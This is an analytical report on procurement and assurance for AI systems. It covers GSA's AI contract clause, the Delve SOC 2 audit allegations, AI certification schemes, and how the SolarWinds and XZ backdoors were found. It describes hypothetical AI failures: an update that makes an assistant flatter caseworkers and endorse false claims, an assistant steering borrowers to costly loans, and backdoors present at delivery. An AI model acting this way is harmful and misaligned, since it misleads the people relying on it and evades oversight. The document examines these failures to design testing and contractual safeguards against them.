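Contractors objected strongly, and GSA published a revised draft on June 17. The accompanying notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), cited the issue's complexity as the reason for seeking public comment again. At a listening session on July 14, officials asked for specific suggestions they could act on, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. GSA received more than 75 written comments by the August deadline and issued the final wording in late September.

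| Subject | March draft | June draft | October version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Any AI that a contractor supplies or uses on the contract | Language models that process government data, except in common products such as word processors or where their role is incidental | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature, including document and productivity tools |
| Truthfulness and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | Contractor must ensure that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
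| Companies further up the supply chain | Contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for four kinds of company | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | The same | At any time |
| Cost of removing a failed system | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Contracting officer sets a cap | At most 25% of the affected order |

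Industry won its biggest concession in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) notes that GSA removed both the "any lawful purpose" licence and the ban on refusals. The revised licence covered only the purposes in the contract and the features that the supplier sells commercially. GSA also replaced a flat ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize the use of" models under American control.

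The Unbiased AI Principles come from an executive order of July 2025, which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. GSA made this duty stricter in June and then removed most of it. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the removal and called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. The order still binds GSA, so suppliers must hand over documents and testing methods related to the principles on request.

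The final clause exempts contractors' internal use of AI unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. This matters to the many firms that use chatbots to draft reports but don't sell AI to the government. Other changes between June and October were worse for industry. The June draft excluded models inside word processors, but the final version expressly covers document and productivity tools. The June draft also let an agency suspend a model until the supplier had dealt with the problem, while the final version lets it suspend a model without naming a problem.

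### The duties that bear on alignment failures

Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends the clause's structure to private buyers but warns that several of its rights are weaker than they look. They are weaker because phrases such as "reasonable efforts" require a supplier to try but not to succeed.

| Duty of the contractor | Deadline | Qualifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
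| Report a change that weakens guardrails, truthfulness or performance, or increases bias | Seven calendar days after identifying it | Change and effect must both be "material" |
| Report a violation of the clause | 72 hours | Violation must be "material" |
| Give access to a successor model alongside the old one | 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one, before the switch | "Reasonable efforts" |
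| Pass on another company's notice that it is retiring a model | Five business days after receiving it | None for the notice; "best efforts" for access to the successor |
| Provide tools for the government's own automated tests | None | "Best efforts" |
| Design, train and configure the model for accuracy and objectivity | Continuing | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Vet and oversee subcontractors | Continuing | "Best efforts" |
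| Supply summaries of an AI agent's recorded steps | Continuing | Best-effort development if the system lacks the capability at the start |

American courts have not settled what these phrases mean. Some treat "best efforts" as the more demanding, and others see little difference. Either way, to prove a breach, an agency has to show what the supplier could have done, which is harder than showing that it missed a deadline.

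The seven-day notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and any harm found. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so a contractor that never tests for flattery or deception may never have anything to report. This gives suppliers a reason to test less, much as liability can discourage a company from monitoring its staff.

Notices about changes also don't reveal faults present from the start. The bank's assistant steered borrowers to expensive loans from its first day, so it would trigger no notice until somebody recognised this as a violation of the clause. A backdoor present at delivery would go unreported for the same reason.

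Paragraph (j) lets the government test for faults regardless of when they arose. Agencies may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". They test the system as deployed and configured for their own users, so the results would also reflect changes to the standing instructions or filters around the model. The March draft required contractors to provide the tools for this testing, while the final version requires only their best efforts to do so. Both drafts also let the government keep its test questions secret, though under the June draft it had to reveal them if it penalised a supplier for bias. Secrecy makes it harder for suppliers to train a model to pass the tests, but also for honest suppliers to reproduce and fix failures.

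The successor window in paragraph (i) lets an agency give the old and new models the same tasks and compare the answers. The company that holds the contract often does not control when the old model is retired. Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, as Zava notes. A reseller with five business days to pass on the notice would have had to tell its agency by October 7, leaving 54 days to test Anthropic's recommended replacement. If Anthropic had given three weeks' notice, the reseller could have met every deadline it controlled and still left the agency about two weeks for testing.

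For AI agents, paragraph (f) requires summaries of the steps the system recorded, which model handled each request and where retrieved information came from. The clause says such a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". An agency could use one to learn that the supplier began sending requests to a different model on a certain day, but not to find out why that model behaves badly.

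### An update that makes the assistant flatter its users

Suppose a benefits office buys an assistant through a reseller in a $2 million order. Caseworkers draft decisions on claims and ask the assistant to check them. The developer, which runs the model on its own servers, then releases an update trained partly on users' approval ratings. The assistant begins to praise weak drafts and accept caseworkers' misreadings of the rules, much as ChatGPT began to flatter its users after an update in 2025.

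The office might be able to catch this beforehand. If the developer calls the update a new minor version, paragraph (i) requires the reseller to use reasonable efforts to offer both versions for 15 days. But if the developer keeps the model's name and describes the update as routine tuning, the reseller can argue that the model has not been replaced.

After the release, the developer is likely to notice a problem first, because it hears from all its customers. The reseller should have passed the clause down to the developer, because the developer handles the office's data and operates the model. Suppose complaints convince the developer on day 5 that the model has become too agreeable. If it takes seven days to tell the reseller, and the reseller's own seven days start only then, the office hears on day 19, after caseworkers have had nearly three weeks of bad checks.

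The developer could deny that there was anything to report. It might call the new manner friendlier and point out that the model answers factual questions as accurately as before. I think most contract lawyers would agree that the office would have the stronger case only if it could show the assistant endorsing false claims.

A test under paragraph (j) could provide that evidence if it measures flattery. Ordinary factual questions don't, because they contain no opinion for the model to agree with. The office could put each question twice, once neutrally and once with a caseworker's mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the opinion changes a correct answer into a wrong one. If that happened in 20 of 500 pairs before the update and 95 of 500 after it, chance would be very unlikely to explain the increase. An office that ran this test every night would detect the change on day 1. It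 needs results from before the update for comparison, so it has to start testing before it notices a problem.

Caseworkers may be the last to complain, since the assistant keeps praising their work. A supervisor might see more successful appeals against the office's decisions, but probably not for months.

The 72-hour rule adds little here. The contractor promised only reasonable efforts towards accuracy, so an update that makes the model more flattering is probably not a violation in itself. If the reseller knew about the change but didn't report it by the seven-day deadline, that failure could be a material violation, which the reseller would then have 72 hours to report.

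The office's best remedy is suspension. It can stop using the assistant on the day the assistant fails the office's test, without proving a breach or waiting for a notice. If the office buys on terms like those in GSA's agreement with Anthropic, with fees for use and no minimum purchase, the payments stop too. The supplier then has a reason to fix the model quickly. The bank could give its supplier the same reason only if its contract let it leave as easily. But suspension also leaves the office's caseworkers without the assistant, and the clause does not oblige the developer to bring back the old version.

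Recovering money is harder. To terminate for cause, the office has to establish a breach. The June draft also required written notice and a chance to fix the breach first, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). After a termination for cause, the reseller would owe at most $500,000, a quarter of the $2 million order, towards decommissioning the system. That money would not cover reopening wrongly decided claims, and the government's standard terms for commercial purchases have long excluded consequential damages for defects in goods it has accepted. The office would probably bear most of the cost of reopening claims itself, as the bank would under an ordinary liability cap.

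### Can a reseller bind a model developer?

The example assumes that the reseller could get the developer to accept the clause, which many contractors doubt they can do. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, that company would have been responsible for its AI provider's compliance with every provision.

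The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) made the same complaint about the June draft, on behalf of companies that sell to the government. That draft gave contractors 30 days to disclose whether a model had been set up to comply with foreign rules, information that developers typically do not give their customers. The Coalition asked for a safe harbour so that contractors would not be liable when a developer refused to cooperate.

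Palantir and Nvidia objected to the clause for different reasons. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does. Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia was concerned about developers who publish a model and never see any government data. Its chief external affairs officer wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

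GSA largely adopted Nvidia's principle. Duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The prime contractor, which holds the contract with the government, remains responsible for carrying out the clause but need only use best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that contractors can demonstrate compliance by producing the terms they passed down, subcontractors' attestations and records of their own checks.

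This provides part of the safe harbour but weakens accountability to the agency. A reseller can vet a developer carefully, collect a signed attestation and keep good records. If the developer then hides a fault, the reseller may still have met the clause's requirements, and the government has no contract with the developer.

Keeping the reseller responsible can still be justified, because it chooses whose models to sell and the agency often has no say in the reseller's agreement with the developer. If every reseller has to ask for the same terms, a developer that wants federal customers may accept them, even if it would refuse them to a 200-person company asking alone. GSA can also avoid the problem by dealing with developers directly, as it has with Anthropic.

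### Why fully open models get an exception

Resellers cannot negotiate with a developer that only posts a model online. The final clause defines three kinds of open AI. It uses "open-weight" in the usual sense, for models with public parameters but no public training code or data. For a fully open model, the developer must publish everything, including the data-processing code and the validation and testing datasets. An open-LLM component is free, open-source software that anyone may use, study, modify and redistribute, such as a program that loads and runs a model.

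A contractor does not have to pass down the requirements on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control for fully open models or open-LLM components, but this exception does not cover models that are only open-weight. For example, it could cover a model that a Swiss university published with all its data and code, but not one for which a Chinese company published only the weights.

Inspectability better explains this distinction than the difficulty of finding someone to sign, which cannot explain it because the publisher of an open-weight model is just as unavailable. Rules on foreign control exist because a hostile government might pressure a developer to plant something in a model. An outsider who has the data and code can look for poisoned training examples and, given enough computing power, repeat the training. With only the weights, the outsider can study the model's behaviour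 but cannot trace where it came from, so the developer's identity still matters.

The exception covers models that can be inspected, even if nobody inspects them. It is also narrow, since few leading developers publish their training data, partly because much of it belongs to other people. A model whose developer releases the training code but withholds the data seems to fit neither of the two model definitions.

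The Professional Services Council (PSC 2026), which represents government contractors, had called the June draft's duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Tying the duties to government data resolves much of this objection, since a developer that only publishes weights never receives any. A company that hosts those weights for an agency does receive data, so it cannot use the exception. Nvidia and more than 230 other companies had argued in a July letter that closed models are not inherently safe either, because they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. GSA's foreign-control rules do not address that risk, which applies equally to American closed models.

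### Costs for small firms, and who decides what counts as a fault

Compliance has fixed costs, such as lawyers, record-keeping and test interfaces. If these came to $100,000, they would be 25% of a $400,000 order but only 0.25% of a $40 million one. GSA's spokesperson told Will that the agency had worked to "reduce duplicative compliance burdens", and the exemption for internal use spares many small firms entirely. The cap on decommissioning costs also helps, because it is lower for smaller orders. But a small firm that sells an AI product still has to meet the same deadlines as Microsoft. PSC had asked for a phased start, but GSA gave about three weeks between the final wording and the date it became mandatory.

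Civil liberties groups worry more about what the government will test for. The list of factors includes "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will that she did not know exactly what that meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still use the clause to coerce a vendor, though he saw less room for this than in the earlier drafts.

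Their concern applies to the clause's most useful powers. An agency that may test for anything and suspend at any time can act on a dangerous fault before it has a legal case. It can also use these powers against a model whose answers it finds politically unwelcome, and a supplier that depends on federal customers may adjust its model to suit the agency.

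## The Delve affair and the worth of a security certificate

Few buyers can write their own contract clause the way GSA did. A bank choosing an AI vendor is more likely to ask for a SOC 2 report, which is an independent accountant's opinion on the vendor's security controls. The bank then relies on the accountant's inspection instead of doing its own. In March 2026 a group of anonymous customers alleged that Delve, a start-up that helped companies obtain these reports, had been producing them with hardly any inspection.

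### How a SOC 2 report comes about

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria for SOC 2 reports. Every report covers security, and a company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company describes its systems, lists its controls (for example, that it deletes a customer's data when the customer leaves) and signs a statement that the description is accurate. An accounting firm then designs tests of those controls, examines the evidence and writes an opinion. The firm needs a state licence and enrolment in peer review to sign the opinion, as the guide site SOC 2 Auditors explains. The company being examined chooses and pays the firm.

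A Type I report covers whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. A Type II report covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Suppose a vendor has a rule that managers must close a departing employee's account within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor checks whether the rule is sensible. For a Type II report, the auditor should pick some employees who left during the period and check when managers closed their accounts.

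Collecting the evidence is tedious, so companies buy software for it from firms such as Delve and Vanta. The software gathers records from a company's systems, supplies template policies and passes the results to the auditor. The software firm may help a company prepare, but only the auditor may decide how to test the controls and what the tests show.

### The allegations against Delve

Two MIT students, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, dropped out in 2023 to build Delve. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator accepted the company, which soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve promised to use AI to get companies through an audit in days instead of months.

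In late December 2025 an unknown sender emailed hundreds of Delve's customers to say that a Google spreadsheet, open to anyone with the link, gave access to their confidential draft reports, and that Delve was writing the auditors' conclusions. Some recipients had already wondered why compliance had taken so little work. They shared what they knew, analysed the leaked files and published the results in *Delve* under the name DeepDelver (2026).

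The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver counted how many of them contained particular sentences. A clumsy line about an "Endpoint Security Solution", for example, appeared in 493. Most coverage instead repeats that 493 reports were nearly identical. Shared wording alone could be innocent, because many start-ups run similar systems and describe them with the same template.

The sections that an auditor has to write are harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports contained the same tests and conclusions, down to a missing verb in "because there no security incidents reported". In all 259, the auditor could not test the deletion of departing customers' data because no customer had left. If each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping every customer during the period, the chance of all 259 doing so would be 0.95^259, or less than two in a million.

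Some drafts already contained the auditor's verdict even though the spaces for the customer's company description and signature were still blank. Someone had also entered "g" as a company name, apparently to test the system, and got back a document that included an independent auditor's report.

| Allegation | Evidence that DeepDelver offers | Delve's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delve generated the reports from one template | Leaked files that anyone can compare | Such templates are standard |
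| Delve wrote the conclusions before the auditor saw evidence | Unfinished drafts that already contain a verdict | Independent auditors are responsible for final opinions |
| Delve supplied fake evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never happened | Screenshots and the accounts of anonymous customers | The materials were templates |
| Delve steered customers to a few auditors who signed anything | The leaked list, company registers and one author's contacts with the firms | Customers can choose their auditor, and the firms are widely used |

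IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) includes both the allegations and Delve's answers. Both sides agree that the leak happened. Kaushik told customers in an email that human error had made public a document with links to draft reports, but said that the fraud claims were false and the customers' reports were still valid.

Delve's strongest defence is that drafts change before an auditor signs them. DeepDelver compared several drafts with the final reports on customers' websites and found no difference except the signature. If the other drafts also went unchanged, Delve's defence mostly shifts the blame to the auditors, who would have repeatedly signed reports containing the same broken sentence. But unchanged drafts would not prove DeepDelver's allegation that Delve's executives intended to deceive anyone.

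### What happened to Delve and its customers

Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory in early April, and Kocalar wrote that Delve and Y Combinator had "parted ways", according to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*. Insight Partners, which led Delve's $32 million funding round, took down its article about the investment and later restored it. Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced they were moving to rival platforms, Inc. reported.

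In a video posted on April 4, the founders apologised for the inconvenience and offered customers free new audits. They also accused a "malicious actor" of buying Delve's service under false pretences and taking internal data, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. Even if that is true, the leaked reports could still be genuine.

One of Delve's customers was LiteLLM, whose open-source software lets developers send requests to many AI models through a single interface. In late March, days after DeepDelver's post, attackers used stolen publishing credentials to release two versions of LiteLLM that harvested passwords and access keys. The versions were online for about 40 minutes, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 report and its certificate for ISO 27001, an international security standard, through Delve.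 Digital Today reported that LiteLLM dropped Delve within days. LiteLLM has since published a new SOC 2 Type 2 report and is recertifying with Vanta.

Nobody has shown that a worthless certificate led to the attack, and companies with honest SOC 2 reports get hacked too. A proper auditor might have asked who held LiteLLM's publishing credentials and how the company protected them, but might also have sampled other controls and missed the weakness.

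The connection matters in court, though. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, lost data in the attack. Two people filed a class action against it in Texas, and their amended complaint of April 5 also names Delve and LiteLLM's developer. Mercor was never Delve's customer, so the plaintiffs' case against Delve depends on a chain in which Delve helped certify LiteLLM, LiteLLM displayed the certificates and Mercor relied on them. WeMoral reports that another class action naming Delve followed in California on April 21.

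No court had ruled on the allegations as of the latest reports, from spring 2026. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, stressed in late May that they remained unproven. The anonymous blogger DeepDelver publicly urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to take an interest, but that request does not show that the agency opened an investigation.

### Why the buyers had not noticed

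DeepDelver needed no special technical access to find the pattern, only a few hundred documents and a text search. But each buyer had only the report of the vendor it was considering, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and a copied conclusion looks normal until you see the same one in another company's report. Confidentiality protects network diagrams and other details that would help an attacker, but here it also kept buyers from comparing reports and noticing the copying.

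A careful reader could still have found oddities in a single report. Every Type II report listed cyber insurance as a control and followed it with an unrelated conclusion about security incidents. Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a listed company, stated that its audit covered all five groups of criteria, although its report contained tests only for security, according to DeepDelver.

Few buyers seem to have read that far. DeepDelver found that many large customers never opened the report and just ticked a box. Others asked for the evidence behind it, such as the results of a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in. These requests exposed the problem in at least one vendor, DeepDelver's own company, which had never had a penetration test and lost several deals while it rushed to do the work properly.

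The vendors knew more than the buyers but had a reason to keep quiet. DeepDelver admits that its writers' company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, sent customers untrue answers based on them and "kept our mouths shut". The price was also a warning sign. Delve first offered the company SOC 2 for $15,000, then dropped the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone on the penetration test, the rate would have been $30 an hour.

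The AICPA has since changed its advice to peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' audits. It does not name Delve in the new guidance, but it warns that checking a single SOC 2 file is often not enough and suggests comparing about five from different partners at the firm. If the reports, risk assessments and tests are identical because the auditor did not respond to each client's risks, the work is "nonconforming", according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026).

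That is a sensible fix, and it would probably have caught the reports in the leak. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, and the audit firm normally chooses and pays its peer reviewer.

### What happens when the audited company pays

An auditor who depends on a company for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient with it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. As with SOC 2, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

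The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 factories. About half kept the usual arrangement. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Other technicians later repeated the measurements at some factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

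Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had passed. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most.

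The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show that moving the payment alone would have worked. The repeat measurements may have mattered just as much. Checks are also easier to repeat for smoke than for security, because a technician can put a probe in the same chimney, whereas a SOC 2 auditor often has to judge whether a control is adequate. But copying a conclusion from a template involves no judgement, and a second auditor could detect it quite easily.

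Lax certificates can also attract untrustworthy companies. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) compared websites that displayed privacy seals with a large set of other sites, using safety ratings from a company that tested sites for spam and harmful downloads. About 5.4% of the sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements, did not show this pattern. In 2014 TRUSTe settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual checks.

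A hypothetical market shows how a security certificate can become a sign of poor security. Suppose 80 of 100 vendors have sound security and 20 don't. A strict auditor passes 95% of the sound vendors and 20% of the unsound ones, while a lax auditor passes every vendor.

| Who audits the vendors | Sound vendors certified | Unsound vendors certified | Unsound share of certified vendors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
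| Strict auditor for all | 76 | 4 | 5% |
| Lax auditor for all | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Sound vendors choose the strict auditor, unsound ones the lax auditor | 76 | 20 | 21% |

If every vendor uses a lax auditor, the certificate is worth nothing, because a buyer who chooses a certified vendor faces the same 20% risk as one who picks a vendor at random. In the last case, certified vendors are slightly worse than average. A buyer who knew which auditor was lax could avoid this, but certificates from lax and strict auditors look the same on a website.

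### What AI certificates test

Even an honest SOC 2 report mostly covers security and would not reveal the loan-steering. Newer certificates address AI directly, and two of them take very different approaches.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers a company's management system for AI: its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. The company hires a certification body to check whether the system meets the standard and whether the company follows that system. The auditor might ask the bank's supplier for its assessment of how the assistant could affect borrowers. The auditor should find out if the supplier never made one, or if it noted the risk of overpriced loans and did nothing about it.

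But the auditor does not have to find out what the assistant recommends. A supplier could assess the risk, run a poor test, record a pass and have a second manager approve it, and the paperwork would show an orderly process. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is therefore better at finding suppliers who aren't looking for alignment failures than at finding the failures themselves.

AIUC-1, the certificate sold by the insurance start-up that Rune Kvist co-founded, requires tests of the AI agent as well as policies and records. At least every quarter, outside testers try to make the agent produce harmful answers, invent facts, leak data or use its tools without permission. The tests could expose an agent that openly misbehaves, such as one that issues unauthorized refunds.

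Quarterly testing would catch the loan-steering only if somebody wrote a test for that behaviour. A tester would have to invent several hundred borrowers, work out the cheapest suitable loan for each and count how often the assistant recommended a more expensive one. Every quarterly round would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

Companies pay for AIUC-1 certification themselves, so the conflict of interest remains. Kvist expects insurers to push for better tests, which could offset the conflict, but only if insurers can influence the tests and enough agents fail for the insurers to notice.

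### Certificates as a minimum standard

One argument for keeping certificates is that they save work. If 500 customers each spent 40 hours inspecting the same vendor, the inspections would take 20,000 hours and exhaust the vendor's security team. One good audit that they all share takes much less work, and a small buyer couldn't do the inspection alone. The prospect of an audit can also change what a company does, as the fall in pollution in Gujarat suggests. For example, if a young AI company has never written down who may release a new model, it has to do so to get certified.

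Cyber Essentials, a British scheme built on five basic controls, including prompt software updates and limits on who has administrator access, provides some encouraging evidence. The British government reports that organisations with those controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Part of that gap must exist because careful organisations are more likely to sign up. Still, the result is the opposite of what Edelman found for TRUSTe, and it suggests that a cheap certificate can be useful if it requires specific things that someone can check.

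A certificate also puts a claim in writing. If a supplier states that outside testers examined its agent every quarter, and they didn't, a customer has a specific false statement to complain about.

The danger is that buyers look no further than the certificate. IANS advises companies to pick five to ten controls at random and check that each has up-to-date evidence, and to ask auditors to confirm in writing that they designed their own tests. The advice is for companies checking their own compliance, but a bank could ask the same of a supplier. It could also request the list of tests behind an AI certificate, see whether any measured the quality of advice to borrowers, and run such a test itself if none did.

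## SolarWinds and XZ Utils: how two planted backdoors were discovered

Anyone who plants a backdoor in a supplier's product will try to keep its paperwork and ordinary test results looking normal. Two attacks on conventional software allow a comparison of how such backdoors are discovered with and without a contract. SolarWinds sold a closed-source product under licence to companies and governments. XZ Utils is a free compression tool maintained by volunteers, and its users have no contract with them. In both cases, the people who found the backdoor were initially investigating something else.

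### A signed update from SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that monitors an organisation's computer network. Orion needs wide access to that network, which made it attractive to spies. The US government has attributed the SolarWinds attack to Russian intelligence.

The attackers put a hidden program on SolarWinds' build server, the machine that turns source code into the finished product. They left the source code that the company's programmers worked on unchanged. When a build of Orion started, the program swapped one source file for a version containing the backdoor, and afterwards put the original back. SolarWinds then signed the result. A digital signature proves that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. Both were true of the update containing the backdoor, so any customer who checked the signature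 would have found it valid.

Customers also had their licences and a security statement on SolarWinds' website, which described good practice in areas such as passwords and access control. They could not use any of this to check whether the finished program matched its source code.

SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dates the first suspicious activity to September 2019 and the first compromised build to February 20, 2020. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, according to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, published by GAO, the audit office that works for Congress. Of these customers, the attackers later broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

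Several customers came close to finding the backdoor. One reported suspicious activity, and SolarWinds investigated it with that customer and two outside security companies without finding the cause. Another customer's report in November also failed to uncover the backdoor. On October 5, 2020, Palo Alto Networks, itself a security company, blocked a malicious program that its Orion server had downloaded, but treated this as an isolated incident.

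FireEye, a security company, noticed in November 2020 that someone had broken into its systems. Its chief executive later said the first clue was a second phone registered to an employee's account for login checks. FireEye's staff traced the intruders back to the SolarWinds Orion server, took the compiled program apart and found the backdoor inside a signed file. FireEye informed SolarWinds on December 12 and published *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) the next day.

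That was 296 days after the poisoned builds began. FireEye had no more access to Orion than any other customer, but it employed malware analysts. Inspecting SolarWinds itself might have revealed less, because the attackers had removed their code from its systems in June. An auditor who examined the build server that autumn could easily have found nothing wrong.

### What SolarWinds' customers, shareholders and regulator obtained

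SolarWinds gave customers a repaired version and free help installing it. No customer is publicly known to have won damages from the company. Ordinary licence terms would have made that hard, and the loss from stolen government email is also hard to value.

Shareholders did better when they sued in January 2021, alleging that SolarWinds had misled them about its security. A court gave final approval to a $26 million settlement in July 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *SolarWinds’ $26 Million Deal in Russian-Hack Suit Gets Final Nod* (2023) reports. SolarWinds' insurers had authorised the deal, according to SecurityWeek. Shareholders had two advantages over the agencies and companies that the attackers had spied on. Securities law gives investors a claim over misleading statements, and the fall in the share price made their loss easy to measure.

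The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but let the SEC pursue its claim that the security statement on SolarWinds' website had misled investors. The two sides announced a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never finalised it. On November 20, 2025 the SEC dropped the case for good. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025) notes that the only condition was a waiver of claims against the government over the litigation. The SEC said in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that it dropped the case "in the exercise of its discretion".

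So the regulator obtained nothing, almost five years after the discovery, and no court decided whether the security statement was false.

### How Andres Freund found the XZ backdoor

XZ Utils is a file-compression tool that one man, Lasse Collin, maintained as an unpaid hobby. At the time of the attack, it was used by nearly 30,000 software packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of the Linux operating system, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

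In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin useful improvements. The next year other correspondents, who were probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and should hand over to someone else. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and gradually gave Tan more authority. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) supplies most of these dates:

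| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| October 29, 2021 | Tan sends a first, harmless change |
| March 18, 2023 | Tan publishes a release of XZ for the first time |
| February 23–24, 2024 | Tan adds the hidden code and publishes version 5.6.0 |
| March 4 | Red Hat's Linux distributions start to see memory errors in XZ |
| March 9 | Tan publishes version 5.6.1, which repairs the backdoor's bugs |
| March 27 | Debian adopts 5.6.1 in a development version |
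| March 28 | Andres Freund privately alerts Debian and other distributors, and Debian goes back to an older version |
| March 29 | Freund publishes his findings |

The backdoor's target was OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to remote servers. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ itself, but several Linux distributions had modified it to report when it had started, and the library they used for this loaded part of XZ. The backdoor would let the holder of a secret key run commands on a server without logging in.

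Freund, a Microsoft engineer, works on the PostgreSQL database and had no role in XZ or OpenSSH. He was measuring a small change in PostgreSQL's speed on an otherwise idle machine when he saw OpenSSH using the processor, though it had almost nothing to do. Strangers' automated login attempts were failing, as they should, but each failure used too much processor time. He told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (*Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln*, 2024) that the popular story, in which he noticed his logins taking half a second too long, is a myth.

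Freund ran a profiler, a tool that shows which parts of a program use the processor's time. It traced the activity to XZ's library but not to a specific function. He then remembered an odd memory error in his PostgreSQL tests a few weeks earlier, after a software update. He measured the login delay only later, to check whether the backdoor was active. A failed login took 0.807 seconds with the new XZ and 0.299 seconds without it. Posting as andresfreund in *A backdoor in xz* (2024), he wrote that the discovery "Really required a lot of coincidences".

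### Why review had missed it, and how open code helped

Tan had split the backdoor into two parts and hidden the larger one in the public repository, where the project keeps its source code, disguised as compressed test files. A compression tool needs damaged files to test how it handles them, and XZ's notes had long described many of these as handmade. A reviewer who opened one would therefore have expected unreadable data.

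Tan put the instruction that unpacked the hidden code only in the release package, the bundle that distributors download to build XZ, and not in the repository. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) explains that it is normal for the two to differ, because projects often add automatically generated files to the package. Somebody could therefore have read every change in the repository without seeing the instruction.

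The malicious code also ran only under particular conditions, such as when XZ was being built as a Debian or Red Hat package for a common type of processor. Freund's own build from the repository did not reproduce the fault, so he first suspected Debian. Tan had also interfered with automated testing in 2023, by arranging for Google's free bug-hunting service to send them its reports on XZ and by making the service's tests run without a feature that the backdoor later used.

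Once Freund was suspicious, he needed nobody's permission to investigate. He could rebuild XZ as often as he liked, and he noticed that one component was about 50 kilobytes too large. He then compared the release package with the repository and found the extra line. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he gave the location of that line and the commands that had hidden the code, so anyone could check his findings. The message also included a colleague's copy of the injected code and a script for detecting vulnerable machines. Freund wrote in it that he was not a security researcher.

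FireEye had to reconstruct what Orion did from the compiled program, and SolarWinds then had to bring in investigators to find out how the backdoor got there. Outsiders could work out much of this for XZ over a weekend, using public files and emails.

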